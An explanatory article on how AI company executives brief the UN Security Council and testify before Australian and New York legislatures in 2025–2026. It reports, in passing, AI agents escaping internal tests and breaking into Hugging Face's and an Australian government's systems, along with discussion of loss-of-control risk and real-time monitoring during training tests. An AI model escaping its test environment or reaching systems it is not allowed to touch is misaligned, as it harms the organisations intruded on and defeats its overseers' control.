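# AI Developers in Government Councils and International Bodies

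## The bodies that deliberate on advanced AI and why developers are invited

Governments and international organisations now meet regularly to discuss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and often invite the companies that build it. On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, along with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, about the risk that people lose control of such systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

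The three company heads at the meeting had different things to report and different reasons for reporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic, like Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are frontier developers, the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Hugging Face mostly hosts models and data sets made by others. Delangue came before the Council as the victim of an accident at OpenAI in July, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

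A council, in the broad sense, is any official body that meets to deliberate on AI, whether it can make binding decisions or only advise. The importance of a developer's appearance before a council depends on the council's powers and on the developer's role in it.

### What the different bodies can do

The Security Council has the strongest legal power of any international body that has taken up AI, because its 15 members can adopt decisions that every UN member state must carry out. But it took up the subject late and has mostly listened. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a forecast from an organisation that follows the Council's work, dates the first formal meeting on AI to July 2023, under a British presidency, and the second to December 2024, under an American one. South Korea convened a debate in September 2025 and France the briefing of September 2026. Debates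 and briefings are not binding, and even a binding decision would ordinarily bind states, which would then have to make the companies on their territory comply.

A legislature can act on a company directly by passing laws, opening investigations and questioning the people responsible. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, with penalties on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The ban would bind developers directly, but only if it became law.

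Scientific panels have no such powers. They assess evidence and leave governments to act on it. The current example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel), a 40-member body that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The United Nations presents it as the first global scientific body on AI.

Advisory committees also make recommendations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set one up for a year in 2023, and The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reports that it had 39 members, including technology executives. Leaders also take advice from individuals. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, advises President Donald Trump on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

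Executive task forces coordinate a government's own work, and their members can often act immediately because they already hold office. In October 2026, Trump announced one for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by four serving federal officials.

Open forums admit the most people, though they make the fewest decisions. The General Assembly resolution that set up the scientific panel also provided for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which companies, civil society and academics take part alongside governments. Diplomats call such forums "multistakeholder".

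Formal power is a poor guide to influence. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the day after the Council briefing, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at the White House and then went to a dinner with Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. A classification of official bodies leaves out such dinners, which have no mandate and publish no minutes.

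### "Super intelligence" in American documents

The name of Trump's task force uses the new federal term for AI. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition is broad enough to cover fairly ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations.

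Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition. He had already used the new term at the Security Council on 23 September, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

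Elsewhere, "superintelligence" has a much narrower meaning. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, gives the usual definition in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed on 29 September, concerns AI systems in general. The Sanders bill uses the older, narrower sense, so anyone applying the administration's definition would mistake it for a ban on all AI. Usage also varies within the government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

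### The roles a company's people can hold

A briefer is someone a body invites to inform it, with no vote and no duty to answer questions. A witness gives evidence to a legislature or an inquiry, which can question the witness and may be able to compel attendance. An expert serving in a personal capacity represents neither an employer nor a state. An adviser holds a government appointment to a standing body that makes recommendations. Companies themselves can be participants in a forum or a drafting process, and they become signatories when they sign commitments agreed with governments.

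These roles depend on the occasion, and one person or company may hold several. Bengio briefed the Council on 23 September and also co-chairs the UN scientific panel, whose members serve in their personal capacity. Anthropic's chief executive briefed the Council the same day, and the company signed the White House accord six days later. Nvidia signed it too, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the other four signatories as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI.

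The roles differ in who chooses the person, whom the person speaks for, and whether the person must answer questions, discloses interests, and shares in the decision. The table shows the usual arrangement for each role, though some bodies depart from it.

| Role | Who chooses | Speaks for | Must answer? | Discloses interests? | Shares in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer | The body, usually on its chair's proposal | Own organisation | No | Not as a general condition | No |
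| Witness | The legislature or inquiry | Self or employer | Often, and sometimes under compulsion | Depends on the chamber's rules | No |
| Expert in a personal capacity | Whoever appoints the panel | Self | To fellow members | Usually, by declaration | In the panel's findings, not in policy |
| Adviser | The government | Self, though often still employed by a company | To the government, in practice | Depends on the legal form of the post | In the recommendation only |
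| Participant or signatory | The organiser; the company can decline | The company | Only as far as the text or the forum's rules require | The company's interest is plain from its name | Yes, over what it will sign |

The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its members, and the state that holds it can shape a meeting by choosing the theme and the guest speakers. In the transcript of the September 2025 debate (United Nations, 2025), the president proposes the invitations and the Council agrees because nobody objects. South Korea's two outside briefers at that debate were both academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford University, according to Security Council Report's preview, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, France chose three company heads and one scientist to speak on nearly the same subject.

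Settings also differ a good deal in whether a speaker must answer and what the consequences are if the answer is wrong. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing names "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors, as Tom's Hardware notes. US securities law makes a company liable to investors if its prospectus misleads them about a material fact. An executive who describes the same danger to the Security Council faces no comparable liability to the states present.

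A company asked to sign a text has a kind of influence that briefers and witnesses lack, because it can refuse. Officials who want its signature have to write something it will accept, even if nobody from the company helps draft it.

### What only the developer sees

Official bodies invite developers largely because developers know things about their systems that governments cannot readily find out. Economists call this condition information asymmetry. With advanced AI it covers at least the following:

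- Unreleased models. A developer can work with its next model well before anyone outside sees it. The US government's early access under Trump's order of June 2026 rests on consent. The order "encourages" developers to open a model to the government and to certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.
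- Training runs, the long computations in which a model acquires its abilities. An outsider may guess from a data centre's power use that a large computation is under way. What the developer is training, and what its staff have noticed along the way, the outsider cannot tell.
- Internal test results. Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and for disobedience, and outside the few jurisdictions with disclosure laws they largely choose what to publish. These tests can themselves go wrong. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests, as Stanciuc recounts.
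- Incidents. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and had reached non-public files. That account is in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The public learned of an intrusion into a state's own systems about three months after it happened.

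When an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, the victim has evidence as well as the developer. In its forensic timeline of the July attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Delangue could therefore tell the Council about OpenAI's agents without relying on OpenAI's word. Incidents that stay inside a developer's own systems leave no such second source, and nobody outside can say how many there are.

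The briefers' proposals address the same gaps. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without an agreed definition of an incident, governments cannot count incidents consistently or compare companies' records.

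Governments that recognise the gap disagree about how to close it. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments need enough "visibility" into AI companies to judge their conduct. He said the leading companies had committed to provide it and called this an offer that both sides should follow through on, which implies that governments did not yet have that access.

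Kratsios started from the same lack of knowledge but argued for less international authority. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council. He wanted such bodies to concentrate on sharing best practices so that each state could build its own capacity. His point has some force, since an inspector who cannot interpret a test result gains little from receiving it. But a state also needs access to models and test results before it can build much expertise in judging them. The American position therefore still requires that access, and under either approach developers remain, for now, among the first people to ask.

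The gap is wider for most states than for Britain or the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and works with the leading labs. Most of the 193 UN members host no frontier developer and have no institute of comparable standing. Guterres told a Security Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change that developing countries have had little say over technologies that will increasingly shape their economies, as Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports. For a government without such a developer or institute, a chief executive's public briefing may be the closest substitute for information that officials in London or Washington can request in private.

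Developers are invited for their knowledge, but also because they control much of what governments might want to change. They can add a safeguard to a training run or hold back a release. Their names also attract attention, which suited the September meeting. A European diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the main objective was to highlight the practical risks of AI losing control.

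Companies may also want the attention. Bengio acknowledged before the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but he replied that the dangerous behaviour of recent months is well documented and has been validated by independent experts. That is a good answer for incidents that outsiders have examined, but it does not help a government judge a developer's claims about a model that nobody else has seen.

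## Company executives as briefers at the UN Security Council

The Security Council's procedure for hearing outsiders is short and doesn't include any check of what they say. Chief executives go through the same procedure as aid workers and UN envoys.

### How an executive comes to speak

Executives' role as briefers begins with the Council's monthly presidency. The state holding it usually plans a "signature event", and AI has become a common topic. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists that month's AI meeting as South Korea's signature event, and a United Nations notice describes the December 2024 meeting as that of the United States.

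Some days before a debate, the Council presidency circulates a concept note, a short paper with background and questions for the speakers. South Korea sent its note with a letter dated 18 September 2025, six days before the debate. According to the United Nations page on the meeting, South Korea used the note to invite states to explain how they approach the responsible development and use of AI, including in the military, and to consider what part the Council might play.

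The presidency also proposes the briefers. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows the Council to invite UN officials, or other persons whom it considers competent, to supply information or give other assistance. The rule sets no further test of competence and does not restrict who employs the person. The Council used it in September 2025 to hear the two professors and António Costa, the president of the European Council. States without a seat on the Council speak under rule 37 instead.

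The Council as a whole formally issues the invitation, and no member objected in 2025. A member that objects to a briefer can ask for a vote. The vote is procedural, so nine of the 15 members can approve the invitation and no permanent member can veto it.

Briefers speak before the members do. According to the transcript of the South Korean debate, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres opened the meeting, followed by Bengio and Choi. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, thanked them and immediately gave his own country's statement. The other members and a number of visiting leaders then read theirs. The meeting lasted about three hours.

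Council briefers are free of many requirements that a legislature can impose on witnesses. They take no oath and face no cross-examination, though members can put questions in their statements and the president can give the floor back to a briefer who chooses to answer. The rules also do not require briefers to declare their financial interests. In 2025 Bengio told the members that he had recently launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI, and that the world needed many more such projects. This disclosure was voluntary, and it allowed governments to consider his role at LawZero when weighing his appeal for research spending.

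Speakers have some reason to be accurate because the briefings are public, and rivals, journalists and other scientists can contradict them. This check works better for claims about policy or published research than for claims about a model that only the speaker's company has seen.

### Who briefed the Council from 2023 to 2026

AI takes up little of the Council's time. The first formal meeting on it, in July 2023, was the Council's 9,381st, and the French one in September 2026 was the 10,228th, according to the official schedule cited in Red Star News' *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026). The four main meetings on AI were therefore among 848 Council meetings in that period. Members have also discussed AI at informal Arria-formula meetings, including one on hate speech and disinformation that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

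| Meeting | Presidency and chair | Briefers from outside the UN staff | From companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (9,381st) | United Kingdom, James Cleverly | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | 1 of 2 |
| December 2024 (9,821st) | United States, Antony Blinken | Yann LeCun (Meta and New York University), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) | 1 of 2 |
| September 2025 (10,005th) | South Korea, Lee Jae-myung | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and LawZero), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) | None |
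| September 2026 (10,228th) | France, Jean-Noël Barrot | Yoshua Bengio (UN scientific panel), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | 3 of 4 |

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the two outside speakers at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, according to IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting*.

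The official description of the briefers was less helpful in 2024. The UN notice listed "one or more civil society representatives" alongside Guterres. These were LeCun and Li, whom Britain's deputy ambassador thanked as professors (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Both were professors, but LeCun was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, which a delegate could not have learned from either label. Nobody concealed his job, which was public knowledge, but the case shows how loosely the Council's paperwork describes its briefers.

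The South Korean list included no company employees, and this affected what the members heard. Choi told them that too much of the field's energy and investment had gone into a single strategy, building ever larger models, and that this left the most advanced systems with a handful of companies in a few countries. She asked governments to pay for shared data sets, public computing power and riskier research. An executive whose company depends on very large models has less reason to make these arguments.

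France invited mostly executives a year later, though the Council's rules had not changed. The numbers in the table depend on which government held the chair and what it wanted from the meeting, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

Before the meeting, reports circulated that Chinese developers would also speak. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relied on two unnamed sources. One said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had been invited to make statements, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, and that plans could change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters when the story ran. On the day of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) repeated the story in the Chinese state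 newspaper Global Times and cited experts who saw it as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role.

Chinese companies very probably did not brief the Council. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that a French official listed four briefers on 22 September, none of them from a Chinese company. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report on the meeting for China's state news agency Xinhua, name the same four as the invited speakers. Xinhua would hardly have left out a speech by a Chinese company. The invitations to Chinese companies may well have been real, but it is unclear whether the companies declined them or somebody dropped the idea.

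Reuters noted that the heads of China's leading developers have rarely spoken in public about AI systems that might deceive people or evade control. All three companies that briefed the Council are based in the United States, so members heard nothing about whether Chinese developers see the same behaviour in their own models.

### What the executives asked for in 2026

Altman spoke in person, and Amodei and Delangue spoke by video. All three and Bengio agreed that fast progress in AI brings risks and creates difficulties for regulators. They disagreed about the main risk and what governments should do about it.

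Altman described two ways things could go badly wrong, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. People could lose control over the future of AI, or power could become concentrated in too few hands, with one person, company or country using the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. In addition to common measures of capability and risk, he asked for standards on safeguards and incident reporting, shaped by governments answerable to their own people. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He also said OpenAI had already slowed its development on its own over safety concerns.

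Amodei put more weight on speed. He said that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier but now wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and that one or two more years of the same progress, perhaps less, would produce what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. He warned that terrorists could misuse models to make biological weapons and that humans could lose control of the models. He argued that the Security Council, and not only economics or technology ministries, should address both dangers.

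dpa-AFX (2026) reports three suggestions from him. The Council could start with "narrow" agreements acceptable to all UN members, and his example was a prohibition on making biological weapons with AI. It could help to build evaluation systems that keep up with the technology. And it could work towards common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) adds a fourth request, for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

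He also promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. A questioner would want to know how much is necessary, who judges it, and what Anthropic would do if a rival kept going, but the Council had no means of finding out. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had pointed out the day before that both he and Altman were calling for a slower pace while continuing to advance their own technology. A company can do both without hypocrisy if it wants a general slowdown but fears being the only one to stop.

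Bengio urged the public and its governments to reject the idea that AI companies are "trapped in a race", arguing that the race comes from the companies' own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). This conflicts with Amodei's view that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". If Bengio is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could already do much of what they were asking governments to require of them, whereas if Amodei is right, restraint by one company mostly changes who wins the race. Both men wanted international rules, but their positions lead to different judgements of a company that keeps developing AI before such rules exist.

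Delangue disagreed with others in his industry about where the danger of AI lies and how to talk about it. He said the "biggest risk" was the asymmetry in who has powerful AI, rather than the technology itself. Attackers may be better equipped than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries may leave the rest behind. On that view, open models, which anyone can download and run, are part of the protection. He asked for more transparency and stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He also criticised "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" in accounts of AI and said that "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions.

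Altman partly agreed with him, also remarking that some statements by people who build AI sound like the plots of bad science-fiction films. The three executives largely agreed on disclosing incidents, but Delangue and Amodei were much further apart on open models than their polite speeches suggest. Shared tests for dangerous abilities are easiest to enforce on a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can add a safeguard later or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A strict testing standard would therefore burden open models, which Delangue was recommending, more than closed ones.

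### How the members replied

Britain used the executives' words to argue for regulation. Miliband told the meeting that technology leaders were saying plainly that the world could not leave the prevention of catastrophe to them alone. He said governments could not ignore them, because they were right, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Such a briefing helps officials who want regulation even if they learn no new facts from it, because it is harder for industry to oppose rules in general after its best-known figures have publicly asked for them, though it can still oppose any particular rule.

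France went furthest in calling for regulation. Foreign minister Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, and he urged states to write rules together within the UN. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a new technology to benefit from it.

The United States rejected the central request. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Kratsios made the same point more mildly. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* quotes him as saying that the frontier of the technology was moving fast, but that this was no reason to halt its development or restrict it with new global structures.

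The American position hardly changed in a year, even though the briefers did. At the 2025 debate, where two academics gave the warnings, the US delegate "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The United States still opposed a global regulator in 2026, when the heads of two leading American AI companies gave the warnings after an AI system had broken into another company's computers.

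China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal weight to be given to development and security. His position is general enough to fit several very different policies. It resembles what China said at the first meeting in 2023, when it warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. Chinese state media had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a tactic to preserve American dominance, according to Reuters.

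According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control over what AI does, that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue must be inclusive, based on consensus and "intergovernmental". Taken literally, that last condition would exclude companies from the talks where governments settle the rules. Like the United States, Russia preferred national control to a global authority, and either country can veto a resolution.

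### What the Council could do with a ban on AI-made biological weapons

Amodei's proposed ban was the most specific and most modest request of the day. A briefer cannot submit a text to the Council, so a member would first have to take up the idea, write a draft and negotiate it with the other 14 members.

The Council could issue the draft as a press statement or as a more formal presidential statement, which the chair reads out at a meeting. Either would create no new legal duties and would need the consent of all 15 members, so any member, permanent or not, could block it.

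The draft could instead become a resolution, which needs nine votes in favour and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. To make the text binding, the Council would normally act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, has called it ironic that a body whose permanent membership still reflects 1945 has to deal with a technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree.

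The Council did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws against terrorists and other non-state groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to make biological weapons by any method. A terrorist who produced a pathogen with a chatbot's help would be breaking laws that Resolution 1540 requires, even without a new ban.

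A bare prohibition on using AI for this purpose would therefore add little. It would be more useful if it made states impose requirements on developers, such as testing models before release for the ability to help with such weapons, refusing dangerous requests and reporting serious attempts. To check compliance, states would need something like the shared tests in Amodei's other suggestions, which are much closer to the global scheme that Washington rejects.

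Given the positions that members stated, probably no permanent member would veto the narrow version. A resolution modeled on the 2004 one would leave each state to write and enforce its own law. That would suit Russia, which wants national controls, and would create no global regulator for the United States to oppose. China had just asked for stronger regulation and more cooperation. This is only an inference from a few speeches, and permanent members sometimes vote for reasons that have little to do with the text. A version with mandatory common tests would very likely fail.

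The meeting produced no such text. RMF24 reported that the session had brought neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of development, and that week's coverage doesn't mention any member offering to draft a resolution on biological weapons. The nearest thing to a collective position is a statement Council members made before the French meeting. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the members committed to keep following what AI means for the Council's mandate and stressed that its use must comply with international law, but took no direct position on how to govern it.

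The request for incident reporting had better prospects outside the Council. Before Trump and Xi met on 24 September, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News. The system would cover part of what Altman, Amodei and Delangue had asked for, but only between two permanent members of the 15-member Council.

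### Delangue as victim, rival and briefer

Delangue qualified as a briefer under the Council's rule 39, which requires only competence, because he knew the July attack at first hand. But he also had an interest in the subject. The attack had harmed his company, which hosts openly published models that compete with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The company was also, as ABC News mentioned in its preview, about to become part of Nvidia, whose chief executive advises Trump. The procedure did not require Delangue to disclose any of this.

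He told Council members that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese AI model to help defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. This is useful evidence as a victim's account, and investigators could check it against the company's records. It suggests that safeguards can hinder defenders during an attack, which supporters of strict safeguards ought to take seriously.

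Delangue was also using the episode to support a policy that is good for his business, and it is weak evidence for that policy. A government can learn little from one successful defence about whether less restricted models help defenders more than attackers in general, because attackers value the same freedom. His remarks about fear raise a similar difficulty. He has earned a hearing when he says that people are drawing the wrong lesson from the attack, because his company had just suffered it, but he would also have good commercial reasons to say so, since he runs a platform for open models.

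A court would have kept these roles separate and let each side respond to the other. The company whose agents broke in and the company they attacked were both at the same Council meeting, but Altman was due to speak first and the format gave him no right of reply. To make better use of such speakers, a presidency could, without a new rule, ask each briefer for a short written declaration of interests and circulate it with the concept note.

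## Company executives as witnesses before legislatures

Testimony is the evidence a witness gives to a legislature or to an inquiry acting for one. Unlike a Security Council briefer, a witness faces follow-up questions, and the legislature can usually use legal powers if the witness stays away, refuses to answer or lies.

Most US congressional committees can issue a subpoena, an order to appear or hand over documents. Defying one is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. A witness who lies under oath about something material commits perjury, and unsworn witnesses who lie in a committee's investigation can be prosecuted under a separate statute on false statements. Public hearings also leave a transcript, so journalists, rivals and later committees can compare the answers with what turns out to be true.

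Australian committees often take evidence without putting witnesses under oath. Instead, the chair warns them that misleading evidence may be a contempt of parliament. Either House can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, and under a 1987 act it can also fine a person up to 5,000 Australian dollars and a company up to 25,000. These fines are small for a frontier developer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is spending more than 717,000 Australian dollars a day on reviewing its own agents' misbehaviour. The maximum corporate fine would pay for about 50 minutes of that review.

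A legislature can generally summon only people within its own borders. It can call a foreign company's local staff or a visiting executive, but it can't force the company's chief executive to travel there to testify. In 2018, after failing to get Mark Zuckerberg to attend, a committee of the British House of Commons used its powers to make the founder of a small American software firm, who was visiting London, hand over internal Facebook documents.

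### The Sydney hearing of 6 October 2026

The committee that questioned OpenAI in Sydney was set up before the scandal that filled its hearing room. According to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), both Houses of the Australian Parliament established the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. The opposition had proposed it and the government agreed. Its remit covered 13 areas, from national security to copyright, and it had to report by 30 November.

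Five weeks later, the prime minister disclosed that OpenAI's agent had intruded into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, in June. OpenAI had found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and began his testimony by apologizing.

The members mostly asked about the delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when members asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, and that "in retrospect" the company should have done what the questioner suggested. His answers explain why OpenAI was late and why it wrote to a generic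 inbox, but not why its staff thought an intrusion into a government system was a matter for technicians.

His most useful concession was to agree with the committee's suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs Medicare. A company would be unlikely to volunteer this in a prepared apology, and Australians learned from it that their government had relied on the intruder to report the breach.

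Kwon also made several statements that someone can check later:

- OpenAI will now notify affected parties at once, even with partial information. It had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours the week before.
- It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and had found no Australian cases beyond those already public.
- It now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not.
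- It would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

The finding of no further Australian cases rests on OpenAI's own review, which the committee could not verify because it had no technical staff inside the company. Nor could it verify Anthropic's evidence. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He added that Anthropic would have reported any breach within days. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, took this remark as a dig at OpenAI. It shows one advantage of calling competitors to the same hearing, since each has a reason to set a standard that the other has missed.

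One of the easier questions came from Andrew Hastie, an opposition member, who invited Kwon to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI to Australian parents and workers. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Unlike the Security Council, the committee also heard from people with opposing interests. The head of the Australian Recording Industry Association warned that artists would be "roadkill" in a deal with AI companies over copyright.

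### What the Australian committee could require

A joint committee gets its powers from the resolution that creates it. Parliament of Australia's *The Resolution of appointment for the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights* is an example from another committee. Such resolutions usually include a power to call for witnesses and documents. The committee could have used that power on Kwon once he was in Sydney, but not on Sam Altman, who declined to appear and sent Kwon in his place.

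A separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres had less success in getting executives to appear. Its chair, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, sent Altman and Dario Amodei written requests to appear in Canberra on 1 October and said both "must front up", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither company attended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reports that both said the invitation had arrived too late and that Anthropic asked for another date. Their complaint was reasonable, since the senators had given them less than a week's notice. But the invitations were only requests, and the senators could do little if executives in California refused.

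Australian committees can also take evidence in private, and publishing that evidence without permission is an offence. Parliament posted video of Kwon's evidence on YouTube, and neither Pearlman nor Information Age mentions a closed session with him.

Parliamentary privilege also protects witnesses, because Australian courts may not rely on what a person told a parliamentary committee to prove a case. The government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law, and any prosecutors would have needed other evidence to prove what Kwon had admitted. This makes it safer for an executive to be frank, but it also makes a confession in parliament less likely to lead to a penalty.

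Soon afterwards, the committee sent early recommendations to the prime minister in a letter of 12 October. The next day, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government had been accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference. If the accusation is true, clearing the advice with ministers made the committee a weaker check on them.

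On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety requirements for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, with a new regulator to enforce them. It said these were in line with the letter. The final report followed later that month with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) lists among them a standing parliamentary committee on AI and independent evaluation of frontier developers. The inquiry committee envisaged evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems.

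The hearing was only part of the reason for all this. The government had already promised mandatory AI standards in the summer, with legislation due in early 2027, and the breach itself had angered the public. The hearing probably helped the reporting duty most, because afterwards neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily oppose one in Australia.

### New York: four companies under oath

The New York City Council held a hearing on 5 October. Its speaker, Julie Menin, called a rare session of all members sitting as one committee. Meta agreed to come in September. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, even though the council had subpoenaed Musk or another representative. Menin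 called this a "direct violation" and said the council would go to court.

The threat of a subpoena got three companies to appear, but not a fourth. A city council's subpoena is also easier to contest than one from Congress. The City Charter lets the council investigate matters concerning the city, and a company based elsewhere can argue that the safety of its models isn't such a matter, or that the council has no power to subpoena companies outside the state.

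The four companies that attended chose whom to send. Logan Graham runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models. The other three witnesses, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta, work on policy. A council that wants to know how a test went may therefore have to question someone who did not run it.

Menin asked each of them to commit, under oath, to not releasing any model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders whom the company had not picked. None of the replies reported in ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) is a plain yes. Dwyer said OpenAI would not release models that it did not consider safe, and mentioned its work with outside evaluators and the American and British governments. That answer leaves the final judgement with OpenAI,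 which Menin's rule would have prevented.

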